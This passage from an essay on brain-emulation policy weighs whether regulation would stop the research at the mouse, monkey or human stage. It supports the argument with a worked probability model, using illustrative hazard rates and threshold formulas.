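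A ban on emulating monkeys would then take away something that many researchers wanted but none had yet. Such bans have been easy to pass, as in New Zealand. Opposition would be stronger here, because patient groups could point to diseases that the research might help treat, and some animal campaigners could point to the living monkeys that emulation might spare. The most useful emulations would also be the most troubling, since a model of depression is only useful if it reproduces whatever in the monkey's brain makes the animal miserable.

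### Stopping at the mouse, at the human, or nowhere

**The mouse** is the monkey's strongest rival as the stopping point if the decision rests on sentience. It is a mammal that would be emulated before the monkey, and people who already want a general ban on sentient AI could apply their principles to it unchanged. A mouse emulation would also be the first convincing proof that the method works on a mammal, which might frighten people more than a later, better emulation. But laboratories use mice in huge numbers, and officials may find it absurd to forbid a virtual mouse while allowing experiments on real ones. A mouse emulation may also arrive before most legislators have heard of the subject.

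**The human** is the strongest alternative to the monkey as the stopping point if likeness to us decides the matter. An emulated person, unlike an emulated macaque, could ask for a lawyer and remember a childhood. That would raise questions about murder, slavery, inheritance and voting that no government could leave to an animal ethics committee. Rules would be almost unavoidable, but they might regulate human emulations without forbidding them, and a donor's consent would remove one of the main objections. Legislators often wait until a problem is close, and they may see an emulated monkey as a sign that they should prepare for human emulation.

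Brain emulation could continue if the work moved to another country or method, or if researchers skipped monkeys, in which case a rule that covered only monkeys would not apply. A worldwide halt requires every capable country to refrain from it for as long as the technology exists, and breaking the halt gets less expensive each year.

### A model with illustrative numbers

A simple calculation shows how these possibilities compete. Suppose that emulation proceeds from the fly to the mouse, the monkey and the human. At each stage, let *h* be the chance that a rule stops the work worldwide, given that the work has got that far. The overall chance of a stop at a given stage is

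*h* at that stage × (1 − *h*) for every earlier stage

The values of *h* below are illustrative guesses. They rise as the emulated brain gets closer to a human one, as the argument from likeness implies they should, and I chose them to fairly strongly favor the view that rules can stop research.

| Stage | *h*, once reached | Chance of reaching the stage | Overall chance of stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
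| Fly | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Mouse | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Monkey | 50% | 66.5% | about 33% |
| Human | 70% | about 33% | about 23% |
| No stop | | | about 10% |

The probability that emulation stops at the monkey is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.3325. The monkey is the most likely single stopping point, but emulation is about twice as likely to stop elsewhere or not at all. The human has the highest *h* but ranks third because there is a two-thirds chance that the work stops before reaching that stage.

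The monkey's lead over the mouse is fragile. Write *m* for the mouse's *h* and *k* for the monkey's. Both stages come after the fly, so that factor cancels, and the mouse is the likelier stopping point when

*m* > (1 − *m*) × *k*, or equivalently *m* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* at 50%, the mouse is a likelier stopping point than the monkey once *m* passes one third, only slightly above the 30% in the table. Even if a rule were certain to stop emulation at the monkey, that threshold would rise only to 50%. By the same formula, the monkey is likelier than the human only if *k* is above 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%.

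In the model so far, nobody skips the monkey. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that researchers who have emulated a mouse go directly to the human, and that a rule about monkeys doesn't stop them. The monkey's overall chance of being the stopping point falls to about 20% and the human's rises to 33%, with 14% for no stop. Even with a 15% chance of skipping, the mouse is slightly ahead of the monkey, and at 18% so is the human. An 18% chance doesn't seem high, since the only detailed roadmap skips the monkey.

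The stages are also unlikely to be independent. Permitting an emulated mouse is a sign that a world is fairly lax about emulating animals, so it may permit a monkey too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be strict, with *h* at 50% for the mouse and 70% for the monkey, or lax, with *h* at 10% and 30%. The averages are the same as before, but the monkey's overall chance of being the stopping point drops from 33% to 29%, almost level with the mouse's. It drops because strict worlds are more likely to stop at the monkey if they reach it, but half of those that get as far as the mouse stop at the mouse.

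A shock could work in the other direction. If an emulated mouse's behavior disturbed people, a lax world might become strict just before anyone started on a monkey. The monkey would also be more likely to be the stopping point if legislators copied the Animal Welfare Act and left out laboratory mice, which could reduce *m* to perhaps 10%. The probability in the table would then be about 43% for the monkey and less than 10% for the mouse. A general ban on sentient AI, which two-thirds of Americans told the Sentience Institute they supported, would make the monkey less likely to be the stopping point if governments everywhere adopted it and applied it to brain emulation.
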